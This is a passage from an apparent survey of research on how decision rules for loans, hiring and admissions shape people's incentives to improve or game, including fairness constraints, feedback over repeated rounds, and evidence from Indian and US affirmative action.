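| 20 units | 100% | 100% | 10 | 10 |

Gupta and colleagues' measure is satisfied in every row. Equal improvability does better if the auditor sets the effort limit at what the loan is worth, because it then compares the share of rejected people in each group who have a reason to try. With a limit of 12 units, that share would be 100% in A and 50% in B. But the definition uses one scale of effort for everybody. If each point took members of B 1.5 units, those who were 10 points short would need 15 units and would give up on a loan worth 12, although the auditor would count them as within reach.

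Recourse also treats approval as all or nothing. In practice, someone just below a lender's cutoff may already have a reasonable chance of approval and gain little from more effort. People the lender already approves need no recourse, but a rule can still lead them to work harder or ease off.

Nguyen and colleagues raise this last point because they want to compare individuals by effort. Two people with a similar cost of recourse must both have been rejected, so the lender has already treated them alike and the comparison is uninformative. Nguyen and colleagues also object that recourse changes with the model, as the loan example shows. Suppose a second lender approves anyone for whom income + 2 × savings ≥ 13. The woman scores 9 there and needs to save only $2,000 more, at a cost of 4 units instead of 8. If a loan is worth 6 units to her, she has a reason to save for the second lender's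 loan but not for the first's.

The applicant's past effort is the same at both lenders, so a lender that wants to reward past effort should not use recourse to measure it. But incentives depend on the model, so a measure of incentives has to change when the model does. Nguyen and colleagues' force-based measure can't show what a new rule would lead people to do.

What people do after a rejection also decides whether equal improvability narrows the gap between groups. In the paper's simulation, each rejected person improves by

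1 / (distance to the bar + 0.25)²

and the lender then resets a separate bar for each group. The formula reflects the idea that people with further to go are less motivated. Equal improvability made the two groups' scores alike faster than demographic parity, equal recourse or no constraint did. In the appendix, the paper reports that it also narrowed the gap under a different model of behaviour where most of the other constraints widened it.

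With this formula, however, a person two units below the bar improves by 0.2, a person one unit below by 0.64, and a person just below by almost 16. The groups' scores start with standard deviations between 0.5 and 2, so people who nearly qualified end up far above everyone else, although a tiny improvement would get them accepted. A person who weighed reward against effort would stop at the bar. The simulation is therefore weak evidence about how fast real groups would converge.

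### Advice that expires or backfires

A rejected applicant may need a year to save $4,000, and the rule may change in that time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) shows a simulation run in which a lender equalised recourse with the kind of penalty Gupta and colleagues used. At the start, rejected people could get accepted by raising one of their two features. Fifteen rounds later, they had to lower both, so anyone who had been following the original advice had moved away from approval.

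Advice can also fail because too many people take it. Suppose a lender has money for 100 loans and sets its bar at 60, the score that 100 applicants reach. It tells everyone else to aim for 60, and 50 people get there. With 150 people qualifying for 100 loans, the bar rises, and those who followed the lender's advice are the first to miss out. Fonseca, Bell and colleagues simulated this kind of competition in *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) and found that recourse stayed reliable over time only under narrow conditions. A lender could promise to keep its original bar for a fixed period, but it would then need money for the extra loans. Without such a promise, sensible applicants will trust the advice less, and those who would be hurt most by a wasted year will trust it least.

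Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven found a different problem in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (2024). Recourse moves people just past the approval threshold, where a model's predictions are least certain, so it can increase the number of mistakes. Suppose 100 rejected applicants each have a 20% chance of repaying, and the lender approves anyone whose chance is at least 50%. Rejecting them all is a mistake for the 20 who, on average, would have repaid. If they all improve to exactly 50%, the lender approves them all, and on average 50 default.

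Judged by effort, the advice succeeded, because 50 of the 100 people would now repay, up from 20. It was less successful for the 50 who took out loans they couldn't repay. If the advice had led only to gaming, 80 would have defaulted. Lenders should therefore judge recourse by how many people become able to repay, as well as by how many get approved.

Ustun and colleagues note that a list of changes for an applicant to make leaves out the rest of the model, so someone who follows it may unknowingly change another feature and be refused again. They suggest asking for slightly more than the minimum change, as a buffer, or listing the features that must stay the same. Lenders may resist giving out either kind of list, because outsiders could reconstruct the model from enough of them.

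### Learning the rule from people like oneself

When a lender doesn't explain its rule, people may try to work it out from those around them. Bechavod, Podimata and colleagues modelled this in *Information Discrepancy in Strategic Learning* (2022), where each group learns about the rule only from its own members' results, as in Efthymiou and colleagues' model. They proved that a rule chosen to maximise the total improvement across groups can lower some groups' true quality.

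A single hiring rule can improve one group and harm another. Suppose an employer values each hour of work experience at 1 and each exam mark at 1.5, and uses a rule that rewards experience heavily. Members of group A have similar marks and differ only in experience, so the rule gets them to improve. In group B, people who work more hours have lower marks because they have less time to study. Members of B see that colleagues with more hours get hired and copy them, gaining 8 hours and losing 6 marks. Their quality changes by 8 − 1.5 × 6 = −1.

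Bechavod and colleagues also found many cases in which all groups improve as much as possible at once. The harm arises because the groups see different parts of the rule, so an employer could reduce it by publishing the weights. In the example, B's members would then learn that marks also count, and might raise their marks instead if the employer gave marks enough weight.

Publishing is harder when the rule includes a fairness constraint, since people may exploit it. *Partial Fairness Awareness* proposes that a lender publish a list of constraints it might be using, such as none, demographic parity, predictive parity and equalised odds, without saying which one applies. Applicants start with an equal belief in each and revise it after every decision:

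new belief ∝ old belief × (probability of the decision under that constraint)^η

where η sets how fast they learn. The paper proves that their beliefs converge on the true constraint. It also reports a smaller gap in approval between groups than under full publication, and more qualified people accepted than under secrecy.

The two advantages conflict, because once applicants have learned the constraint, they know as much as if the lender had published it and can exploit it in the same way. The paper's results are consistent with this. With η at 0.5, the measure of qualified people accepted rose from 0.561 after 5 rounds to 0.597 after 40, while the gap between groups grew from 0.182 to 0.196.

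The paper sets η to 0.002 in its main runs, which makes learning extremely slow. Suppose an applicant thinks two constraints are equally likely, and each of 40 decisions is three times as likely under the first as under the second. Ordinary updating would make her almost certain of the first after a few rounds. With η at 0.002, her belief in it moves from 50% to only about 52% after all 40. When learning is this slow, a small gap may only mean that people haven't yet worked out how to respond. Few people apply for 40 loans, and those who can withstand repeated refusals will learn sooner than the rest.

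### Telling borrowers their score

Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman tested a simpler kind of information in *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (2021). Most large US lenders use FICO scores. Working with the student lender Sallie Mae, the researchers randomly chose which of more than 400,000 borrowers would receive quarterly emails saying that an updated score was available to view. The lender's rule and the effort needed to raise a score stayed the same, so any difference in behaviour came from the emails.

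Borrowers who received them were less likely to fall behind on payments and had slightly higher scores. In a follow-up survey, they were also less likely to overestimate their score. This fits the payoff formula, in which people who think they are already above the cutoff have no reason to make an effort. Paying on time is also closer to improvement than to gaming the score.

The average gain in credit score was less than one point on a scale from 300 to 850. That average includes borrowers who never looked at their score, so the effect on those who did was probably larger, but it is still small compared with the gaps that keep many people from getting a loan. A score also shows people where they stand but not which change would help most. A borrower who is 5 points short may need only a reminder to pay on time, while one who is 100 points short may conclude from the same email that trying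 isn't worth it.

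## What happens over repeated rounds

After each round of decisions, a lender or employer sees how the people it chose turned out and adjusts its rule. People respond to the new rule, and the lender or employer uses their response to set the next one. Over repeated rounds, two groups that start out identical can become very different, and a rule that loses a lender money in its first year can make up the loss later. In some models of this loop, people weigh whether the reward is worth the effort, while others assume how people change after they are accepted or rejected.

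### How low expectations confirm themselves

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) model employers who choose which workers to promote to a better job. Effort is modelled as workers' choice, made beforehand, of whether to train for that job. Employers see a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has trained. As in the earlier yes-or-no models, a worker trains if the extra chance of promotion, multiplied by the value of the job, at least covers the cost of training. But here the promotion rates for trained and untrained workers depend on the share of the group that employers believe has trained. A belief is self-confirming if the resulting rates lead exactly that share of the group to train.

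Suppose the better job is worth $9,000 to a worker, and the cost of training is spread evenly from $0 to $10,000 in both groups. On the test, 40% of the people who trained pass and 60% get an unclear result. Of those who didn't train, 20% get an unclear result and 80% fail. An employer gains 1 by promoting someone who trained and loses 3 by promoting someone who didn't, so it needs to be at least 75% sure that a worker trained. It always promotes those who pass. An unclear result is three times as likely from a trained worker as from an untrained one, so the employer can be 75% sure about a worker with that result only if at least half of the worker's group has trained.

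| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share employers believe have trained | 72% | 36% |
| What they do with an unclear result | Promote | Don't promote |
| Chance of promotion with training | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of promotion without it | 20% | 0% |
| Gain from training | $7,200 | $3,600 |
| Share who train | 72% | 36% |

The two groups have the same abilities and costs and take the same test, yet employers are right about both. If employers had expected 72% from B, B would have reached 72%. B's members would then have won more promotions, and employers would have been better off too, with more trained people to promote.

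No employer can change this alone. Workers train before they know which employer they will meet, so a single firm that gives B workers the benefit of the doubt loses money on untrained workers and hardly changes anyone's incentive to train. Coate and Loury note that requiring employers to treat equal test results equally would solve the problem, but a regulator would need to see everything employers see to enforce it.

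A trained worker from B could offer the employer a bond that he forfeits if he turns out to be untrained, but few people who want a better job could afford one large enough to cover an employer's loss. The two sides might also disagree about why someone did badly.

### When a quota patronises

A regulator can more easily check that employers promote the same share of each group. Employers in the example promote 78% of A, and must now promote the same share of B. Suppose A makes up 90% of workers. Employers would lose many good workers if they turned away people in A with unclear results, so they lose less by promoting more of B. They promote everyone in B who passes or gets an unclear result, and some who fail.

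| | Share of B believed to have trained | Share of failures in B that employers promote | Chance of promotion in B without training | Share of B who then train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 36% | 56% | 65% | 32% |
| Round 2 | 32% | 59% | 67% | 29% |
| Long run | 28% | 61% | 69% | 28% |

Members of B who train are now certain to be promoted, but those who don't train are promoted 69% of the time anyway, so the gain from training falls from $3,600 to $2,800. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. The promotion rates are equal, but employers correctly believe that fewer members of B train than before. Lifting the quota would return B to where it started, so the quota has to be permanent.

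An equilibrium in which 72% of both groups train also satisfies the quota, but it is unstable. If employers think that even slightly fewer people have trained in B than in A, they promote a few people in B who fail, a few more people in B choose not to train, and employers' beliefs about B drift down to 28%.

Whether a quota removes a stereotype depends on the figures. Suppose the job is worth $6,000 and promoting an untrained worker loses the employer only 1.5, so that employers promote workers with unclear test results if a third of their group has trained. Without a quota, 48% of A and 24% of B train. With one, B's share rises to 33% after one round and 37% after two. The regulator can then lift the quota, because employers will now promote B workers with unclear results, and B's share goes on to 48%. Employers had to match a promotion rate of 58% instead of 78%, so they promoted fewer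 people who failed. As a rough guide, Coate and Loury suggest that a quota will remove a stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even when the incentive is as strong as it can be.

Employers in the model can promote as many people as they like, so the pessimistic result applies better to promotions, loans and licences than to contests for a fixed number of university places.

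They prefer to reward workers directly. If members of B in the first example received an extra $4,000 for winning the better job, training would be worth 0.4 × $13,000 = $5,200 to them, and 52% would train. Employers would start to trust B's unclear results. The government could then withdraw the bonus, and B's training rate would settle at 72%. Paying employers to promote B works less reliably, since a large payment leads them to lower their standards so far that workers no longer have a reason to train. The bonus to workers fails only if employers promote nobody from the group, because then nobody can collect it.

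Coate and Loury's argument also applies to groups that differ from the start. If training costs group B more, and the standards for both groups are low enough that lowering them further weakens the incentive to train, even a modest preference for B widens the gap in how many people train.

In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced in the laboratory the equilibrium in which a quota removes the stereotype. Under conditions that should have led to the patronising equilibrium, participants invested more than the theory predicted. They attribute this to a certainty effect, the tendency to overvalue a sure thing. That fits the example, where training makes promotion certain for members of B. The result is some reassurance about quotas, although people in a laboratory choose between small sums and don't give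 up their evenings for a year.

### One rule, two stable outcomes

In Coate and Loury's model, employers treat the groups differently. Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, found that unequal effort can also persist under a single rule that ignores group. In their model, people invest under the same condition as in Coate and Loury's, but qualified people from different groups look different to the decision-maker. In each round the institution retrains its rule to maximise its gain on the current population, and people then decide again whether to invest.

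Suppose a college sees a test score between 0 and 1. Qualified people in group A score above 0.7 and unqualified people below it. The test understates group B, where the dividing line is 0.5. The groups are equally large, the college gains as much from a qualified student as it loses from an unqualified one, and admission is worth half of what qualifying costs the person who finds it hardest. Their formulas then give three bars at which nothing changes any more:

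| Bar | Share of A who invest | Share of B who invest | If something disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 36% | 50% | Returns |
| 0.58 | 42% | 42% | Moves away |
| 0.70 | 50% | 30% | Returns |

With the bar at 0.7, the college admits every qualified member of A and no unqualified ones, so members of A have a strong incentive to qualify. It rejects qualified members of B who score between 0.5 and 0.7, so fewer people in B qualify. Because the college then loses fewer good students from B, it has no reason to lower the bar. At a bar of 0.58, both groups invest at a rate of 42%. But if either group's rate rises slightly, the college does better by moving the bar to 0.5, and if either group's rate falls slightly, it does better by moving the bar to 0.7. The gap persists in both cases, and which group is behind depends on chance or history.

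Liu and colleagues obtained a similar result for two groups that are mirror images, as when recommendation letters praise equally good men and women for different things. If the best rules for the two groups point 45 degrees apart, the group whose rule the college adopts gets the full incentive and the other gets half. A compromise rule would give each three quarters, but the college gains more by adopting either group's rule. When the college loses more by accepting an unqualified person than it gains by accepting a qualified one, the rule swings back and forth between the groups indefinitely.

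One remedy is a separate rule for each group. If a perfect rule exists for each, this brings both groups to their highest possible investment. If not, each group faces the situation Coate and Loury described, and a group with few qualified members can get stuck under a strict rule when a shared rule would have given its members more reason to invest. Liu and colleagues ran the model on the 2003 credit scores with invented costs of investment. Separate rules raised the share of white and Asian people who qualified and lowered it for Black and Hispanic people, with each change under three percentage points. With other invented costs, the losses were large, and which group lost depended on where the groups started.

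The other remedy is to pay part of the cost of becoming qualified, which creates a better equilibrium for the group that receives the help, whether or not the decision rule is perfect. This subsidy pays for improvement, such as tuition at a good school, whereas the one that left no candidate better off in Hu and colleagues' example paid for gaming. In the simulations, however, large subsidies for Black borrowers lowered investment in other groups. Very large ones made Black borrowers' own investment rise and fall in a cycle, with a lower average than under a smaller subsidy.

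### When the decision itself changes people

In the models so far, people look ahead to a rule and decide whether to make the effort. Another family of models starts after the institution has accepted or rejected people. In *How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?*, Zhang, Tu and colleagues (2020) give each group four fixed probabilities of being qualified in the next round, one for each combination of current qualification and the institution's decision. They acknowledge that these numbers combine people's willingness to make an effort, how much of a burden it is and how much support they get from their community. So the model takes effort as given, as the simulations of copying and of equal improvability did.

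The probabilities can express two opposite ideas. An accepted person may get better resources and improve, which Zhang and colleagues call the leg-up effect, or may relax, which they call lack of motivation. The share of qualified people in the next round is

new share = (share qualified now × chance they stay qualified) + (share unqualified now × chance they become qualified)

Suppose a strict bar accepts 50% of qualified and 10% of unqualified people, and a lenient one accepts 80% and 30%. With a leg-up effect, 90% of the qualified people who are accepted and 60% of those who are rejected stay qualified, while 50% and 20% of the unqualified become qualified. With lack of motivation, each pair of figures is reversed. If the bar stays where it is, the group settles at these levels:

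| | Strict bar | Lenient bar |
|---|---|---|
| Leg-up effect | 48% qualified | 64% qualified |
| Lack of motivation | 65% qualified | 55% qualified |

A fairness constraint that lowers B's bar therefore helps B catch up in the first case and sets it back in the second. Zhang and colleagues reach the same general conclusion when the institution keeps updating its bar. In their model, one constraint can narrow or widen the long-run gap, depending on which effect dominates and how the groups' features differ. A lender could in principle estimate the four numbers from its records, but they would not stay fixed if it changed the rule, because people who know the bar has dropped may respond differently to the same rejection.

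*Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018) drew attention to this kind of harm. In its model, as Jabbari and Wang describe it in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* (2026), a borrower's credit score rises after they repay and falls after they default, and the scores of rejected applicants stay the same. Nobody in the model chooses how hard to try. The 2018 paper looked one round ahead and found that demographic parity or equal opportunity can lower a group's average score or leave it unchanged, in cases where a lender who cares only about profit would do no harm.

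Suppose a borrower's score rises by 75 points after repaying and falls by 150 after defaulting, and a default costs the lender four times what it earns on a repaid loan. The lender breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, while a borrower's score stays the same on average if their chance of repaying is 67%. Group B has 100 applicants, of whom 20 have an 85% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 50% chance.

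| Loans to B | Lender's profit (in repaid loans) | Average change in B's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | +8 points |
| 40 | −5 | +10 points |
| 60 | −35 | +2 points |
| 80 | −65 | −5 points |

For example, a lender that maximises profit might make 20 loans to group B. A fairness constraint that raises this number to 40 improves B's scores more than no constraint would. At 60 loans, B's scores improve less than they would without the constraint, and at 80 they fall. Demographic parity can have any of these effects, depending on how many loans the lender makes to group A.

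Borrowers between the two break-even points, such as those with a 70% chance of repaying, lose the lender money now but tend to become better customers. Jabbari and Wang ask whether a patient lender should therefore want to lend to them. They call a policy fair if the groups' average scores end up within a set distance of each other, and they measure the price of fairness as the share of profit the lender gives up by using the best fair policy. If the best policy earns 100 and the best fair policy earns 30, the price is 70%. In a single round the price can approach 100% even when the two groups start almost identical, but over many rounds it can shrink to almost nothing if the lender keeps investing in people whose scores should rise. In their simulation of a million people over 100 rounds, this policy narrowed the gap between the groups and earned more than the policy that maximised each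 round's profit.

The theorem behind this is weaker than it sounds because its main version requires everyone worth investing in to have only a tiny chance of failing, but the borrowers in the example who lose the lender money fail 30% of the time. The simulation dropped some of these assumptions and still gave good results. The policy also never lends to people whose scores would be expected to fall, who make up 60 of B's 100 applicants in the example. The theorem allows a gap to remain between the groups that depends on these people's scores. The model doesn't consider whether they could become good borrowers by their own effort.

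Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, compare decision rules before and after they have changed the population. A lender chooses how much weight to give fairness using past data, in which more fairness always costs more. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that a higher weight can still benefit the lender once the population has changed. When fairness means helping the disadvantaged group without rejecting more people from the other group, this happens if accepting the disadvantaged group's borderline applicants makes them cheaper to serve in the next round than rejecting them would. In their example, a borrower with an 80% chance of repaying gains 30 points on average from a loan and nothing from a rejection, so lending to more such people benefits the lender later.

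They also warn that a lender that measures its gain by accuracy can benefit from harming borrowers. Its predictions are least accurate for applicants with an even chance of repaying. If a bad loan cuts someone's chance of repaying to 10%, the lender can reject them next time and be right nine times out of ten. A lender that counts only profit and loss on the loans it makes has no such incentive to damage its customers' credit, although it doesn't pay for the damage either.

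According to Valdrighi and colleagues, Somerstep and colleagues showed in 2024 that the effects of decisions can also remove the conflict between common fairness measures. But if decision-makers use those effects to steer a population until its groups match, the groups may match only because the advantaged group declined.

### Learning from people who react and people who vanish

All of these decision-makers know how many people in each group are qualified, but a real lender has to learn those numbers from data that its own rule has shaped.

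Suppose a borrower's chance of repaying, in percent, is their true score plus 20. The lender breaks even at 80%, so it wants to accept true scores of 60 and above. Members of group A can raise their observed scores by up to 10 points through gaming. If the cutoff is 60, everyone in A with a true score from 50 to 60 games their way to exactly 60, and these people repay 75% of the time on average. The lender sees the losses, retrains and raises the cutoff, and people game their way up to the new one. The process stops at 65, where those who just reach the cutoff have true scores from 55 to 65 and repay 80% of the time on average. If group B is small and its members can add only 4 points, the lender now accepts people in A with a 75% chance of repaying and rejects people in B with an 80% chance. Each retraining step was reasonable, and none used group membership. A lender that foresaw the gaming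 would set the cutoff at 70 from the start, which would reject even more of B.

Research on fairness when people respond strategically to decision rules has often looked at a single round. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) describe two 2024 papers, by Xie and Zhang and by Somerstep and colleagues, as satisfying fairness over one such round and assuming that the decision-maker sees every outcome.

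Lenders never learn whether the people they rejected would have repaid. Suppose 50 people in each of two groups, A and B, would repay a loan, and a lender accepts 40 of them in A and 20 in B. The true positive rates are 80% and 40%. But among the people the lender knows repaid, it accepted 40 out of 40 in A and 20 out of 20 in B, so equal opportunity seems to hold. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that the gap in equal opportunity is always zero when measured only on accepted applicants.

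Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions adds an error equal to the rejection rate times the average mistake about rejected people. If the lender rejects 60% of B and underrates the share of good borrowers among them by 20 points, it underestimates B's overall share by 12 points. This error could hide the change the lender hopes to see. If people in B begin to save more and work longer but still fall short of the lender's cutoff, the lender has no repayments to learn from and no reason to revise its opinion of them. That opinion may be false, whereas the stereotypes in Coate and Loury's model depended on true beliefs.

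The remedy is to accept some people whom the current rule would reject and observe their outcomes. Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning method that does this while limiting the possible error in each group. In partly simulated environments, it was about as fair as a learner that could see every outcome. People's features change over time in this model, but only in a fixed response to decisions, so effort is again assumed. Lending to people who are likely to default also costs money and, as the earlier example shows, can damage their credit.

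### Promotion and relegation

Repetition can also make honest effort more attractive, because someone who learns a skill keeps most of it for the next test, while someone who fakes it has to fake it again. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model a person moving through levels, each with a higher bar and a higher reward. In each round, the person can improve, game the test or do neither, and then moves up, down or stays at the same level.

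In a single test, a person takes the cheaper route, which is usually gaming. Over many rounds, the true cost of improving is

cost of improving × (1 − β × γ)

where γ is the share of a skill that survives to the next round and β is how much the person values the next round relative to this one. Suppose a unit of skill takes 0.8 units of effort to learn and 0.4 to fake, and γ and β are both 0.8. Learning a unit now saves 0.8 units of learning in the next round, which is worth 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51 today. The net cost is 0.29, less than the cost of faking. Huang and colleagues prove that if the net cost is higher than that of gaming, no set of bars will get the person to improve.

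Huang and colleagues also assume that each level brings a boost in skill, as when a pupil who does well gets more of the teacher's attention. If 80% of skill survives each round and the boost is 1 point at the second level and 2 at the third, a person's skill holds steady without further work at 5 points on the second level and 10 on the third. Those are good places to set the bars. If the bar for the third level were 8, people could cheat their way up and then let the boost raise their skill past it. If it were 13, they would have to keep working just to stay there. Huang and colleagues prove that a person can climb as high as the designer wants by honest effort alone if the bars are at the steady points, the reward for each level is large enough and cheating isn't too easy. Without the boost there is a limit, because at some point replacing the skill that fades each round takes more effort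 than the reward is worth.

This requires people who look far ahead. In the companion paper *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026) study people who consider only the next decision and who always prefer gaming if it takes less effort. The paper compares someone who never games with someone who never improves, and looks for thresholds, rising in small steps, at which the honest person does better in the long run. A person who thinks only one step ahead would have no way of finding that out, so the comparison is a better argument for teaching people how the sequence of decisions works than a prediction that they will improve honestly.

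Neither paper compares groups, but their formula suggests that a ladder could lead groups to invest differently. If only half of a skill survives from one round to the next, as might happen to a woman who leaves work for some years to look after children, the net cost of learning in the example rises from 0.29 to 0.48. Cheating costs only 0.4, so she will never improve under the ladder, wherever its bars are set.

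The ladder can also fail if its designer overestimates how much skill people keep between rounds. In one test, Huang and colleagues designed a ladder for people who keep 88% of their skills and then simulated people who keep 80%. All of them ended up gaming the tests, and the designer lost 82% of the value that the right ladder would have produced. An employer that designed its promotion ladder around the typical man's career could overestimate how much skill women keep, and many women would then cheat on tests that the men passed honestly. Underestimating how much skill people keep lost the designer less than 1% of the value, so an employer unsure about its workers does better to assume that skills fade quickly.

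## What people did when the rules changed

In the models, a quota can make a disadvantaged group work harder or ease off, depending largely on how far its members are from the cutoff. Governments have introduced, extended and withdrawn quotas often enough for economists to study how people responded. Almost all of this evidence concerns rules that people wrote and applied, such as reserved government jobs and preferences in university admissions, and very little concerns algorithms. Most of the studies infer effort from measures such as years of schooling, grades or attendance, and few observe it directly.

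### Reserved jobs and years of schooling

India runs the largest affirmative action programme in the world. It first covered the Scheduled Castes, who have traditionally faced the worst discrimination, and the Scheduled Tribes. It later added the Other Backward Classes (OBCs), who on most measures fall between those groups and the upper castes. In 1993 the federal government reserved 27% of its jobs for OBCs. Khanna (2020), in *Does Affirmative Action Incentivize Schooling?*, asked whether OBC children then stayed in school longer, even though most were years away from being able to apply for these jobs.

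Each kind of government job required a minimum level of schooling:

| Kind of job | Share of government jobs | Schooling required |
|---|---|---|
| Groups A and B, mostly senior civil servants | 11.5% | High school or a degree |
| Group C | 58% | Middle or secondary school |
| Group D | 30.5% | Literacy or primary school |

The Supreme Court did not let the government relax the minimum schooling requirements for reserved candidates, so the quota made a job easier to get only for OBCs who had finished the required level of school. These candidates still had to compete in tests or interviews, though only against each other for the reserved posts. In the lending model of Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, by contrast, a fairness constraint gave people less reason to improve because it lowered the standard they had to meet.

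Khanna used a survey of about 540,000 people from 2000. Those who were 18 or older in 1993 had mostly left school and could no longer respond to the quota, while younger people could. The simplest version of the estimate compares the two age groups inside and outside the OBCs. The figures are average years of education, relative to older people outside the OBCs:

| | Too old to respond | Young enough to respond | Change |
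|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 0 | −0.59 | −0.59 |
| OBCs | −1.21 | −1.00 | +0.21 |
| Gap | 1.21 | 0.41 | −0.80 |

The estimated effect is 0.8 years of schooling. This estimate comes from difference-in-differences, a method that assumes the gap would have stayed the same without the quota.

Young people outside the OBCs had less schooling than their elders, probably because many of them were still at school in 2000. The estimate may mix pupils who stayed on longer with pupils who moved through the grades faster, and the gap could change once they have all finished school. Upper-caste pupils may also have reacted to the quota. If they became discouraged and left early, the estimate is too high, and if they studied longer to compete for fewer open posts, it is too low.

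Khanna's checks make most other explanations less likely. Muslims and poor upper-caste Hindus, who got no quota, did not catch up as OBCs did, even though India was building schools and hiring teachers in these years, which should have helped every poor group. OBCs gained about 1.1 years of schooling compared with these two groups alone. OBCs who had already left school by 1993 did almost no catching up. Wealthier OBC families, whom the law excludes as a "creamy layer", gained less than half as much as eligible ones, and even that gain may have come from some families hiding their income.

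The size of the effect is harder to explain. An OBC worker in a government job earned about $485 a year more than one in another enterprise. Even if the quota raised the average pupil's chance of getting such a job by 5 percentage points, which is generous given that the public sector held 2.5% of all jobs, the extra chance would be worth about $24 a year. That seems little for nearly a year more of school. Families may have cared more about the security and standing of a government post than about the pay. They may also have overestimated their chances, since newspapers and politicians discussed the quotas constantly. People respond to the reward they believe in, as they did in the experiments on AI assessment. If families did expect too much, the response could fade as they see how few of their neighbours get a job, but the survey came only seven years after the reform, too early to tell.

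Pupils responded to the levels of schooling that the jobs required. Fewer OBC pupils ended up illiterate or with only primary schooling, and more reached secondary school or college. The largest shift was at secondary level, which could qualify them for the largest class of jobs. Khanna had considered that some pupils who would otherwise have finished high school might leave after middle school and settle for a lower post, but on average this did not outweigh the gains. Years of schooling don't measure learning, so a pupil who stays two more years only for the certificate counts the same as one who studies hard.

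### Larger quotas and borderline groups

Indian states also set their own quotas for state jobs and colleges, which vary widely. Khanna measured a quota's intensity by dividing the share of places reserved for OBCs by their share of the population. This was 53/36 = 1.47 in Karnataka and 13/40.5 = 0.32 in Madhya Pradesh. Each extra unit of intensity raised the effect on young OBCs by about 0.19 of a level, on a scale of seven levels of education from illiterate to college graduate. Moving from Madhya Pradesh's quota to Karnataka's would add about a fifth of a level. The estimate is shaky because its statistical significance depends on whether one allows for shared errors within 30 states or within 77 smaller regions.

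In Khanna's fitted curve across the states, the effect on attainment rose with the programme's intensity, but more and more slowly. Khanna takes this as a sign that very intensive programmes could lower attainment, but the curve flattens without turning down, so it is evidence of diminishing gains and not yet of a loss. This shape could arise because employers distrust the group's qualifications, as in Coate and Loury's patronising equilibrium, because pupils feel sure of a place, or because pupils leave early for the many low-level jobs open to them. The curve alone isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

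The third comparison is between groups that just qualified for a quota and groups that just missed out. In 1990 a commission in the state of Haryana scored each subcaste out of 60 on 35 indicators of disadvantage, such as dropout rates, sanitation and family assets. Subcastes that scored above 30 became eligible for reserved jobs and college places. Those just above and just below the cutoff were much alike, so a jump in schooling at the cutoff probably came from the quota. Young people in subcastes that just qualified got about 1.2 more years of education than those in subcastes that just missed out, while older members of the same subcastes showed no such jump.

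This method avoids the problem that the groups might have converged anyway, but it depends on 27 subcastes in one state. The larger effect fits the idea of a dropout threshold. Khanna notes that many children in the most disadvantaged subcastes get no schooling. A reserved clerk's job gives a child who would never learn to read little reason to study, but it may keep a child in school who would otherwise leave at 14. A quota can therefore give the most help to members of a disadvantaged group who are already closest to qualifying, and leave the rest further behind them.

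In 2008, India extended the 27% quota for OBCs to colleges funded by the central government. Bhattacharjee (2018), in *Spillovers in Affirmative Action*, found that college enrolment then rose by 2.9 percentage points more for OBCs than for other groups. This is weaker evidence about effort than the effect on schooling, because a college that reserves places for a group will enrol more of its members even if none of them studies harder.

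### Gains that went to men

The 1993 job quota had no separate provision for women, and Khanna's estimates combine men and women. *Affirmative action, education and gender* (Cassan, 2019) studied an earlier change in India and looked at men and women separately.

When India redrew its state borders along linguistic lines in 1956, it left the old lists of Scheduled Castes unchanged. For the next twenty years, members of the same subcaste could have the status in one part of a state and lack it in another. A 1976 law removed most of these geographic restrictions and gave the status to 2.4 million more people. Cassan used a national health survey from 1998–99 to compare people who gained the status under this law with members of the same subcastes who had held it since the early years of independence. Cassan also compared them with two other groups that faced similar discrimination but did not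 get the status.

Scheduled Caste status brought reserved jobs and university places, along with free secondary schooling, scholarships, hostels and school meals. It therefore both raised the reward for studying and lowered the cost. Literacy rose by about 10 percentage points and secondary school completion by about 7, though both figures are imprecise. Cassan found only slight signs of a rise in higher education, the focus of most political argument about quotas. The survey was done more than twenty years after the reform, so the gains in schooling had lasted into adulthood.

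The survey shows gains only among men. If men and women were equally numerous, an average rise of 10 points that went entirely to men would mean a rise of 20 points among them. An audit that compared only castes would show progress, even though the gap between men and women within the Scheduled Castes had widened by 20 points. The estimates are imprecise, so women may have gained a little without the survey showing it, but they clearly did not gain as much as men.

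The rule did not distinguish between the sexes, so the difference must come from how people responded to it. In the payoff formula, girls could have had a lower reward, if fewer women expected to take a government job, or a higher cost, if girls had more work to do at home. Parents also make many of these decisions, and some may have put a son's schooling first because they expected him, and not his sister, to support the household. Models of strategic classification assume that the person who makes the effort also chooses it and collects the reward, but this is often untrue for a twelve-year-old girl.

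Cassan connects the result to intersectionality, the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw's idea that people who belong to two disadvantaged groups can fall outside the protection meant for either. The Indian evidence is a practical reason to check how every fairness rule affects women within each race or caste, as well as each race and each sex.

### American pupils before university

In 1996 a federal appeals court stopped universities in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi from considering race in admissions. The Supreme Court allowed it again in 2003 in *Grutter v. Bollinger*. Akhtari, Bau and Laliberté (2024), in *Affirmative Action and Precollege Human Capital*, used the reversal to study pupils who had not yet applied to university.

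In national data on the SAT admissions test, the effects were positive for both white pupils and underrepresented minorities. In Texas school records, racial gaps in grades, attendance and college applications narrowed. Together, these results come closer than any other evidence to showing that effort rose on average and in each group, and that the gap between groups shrank.

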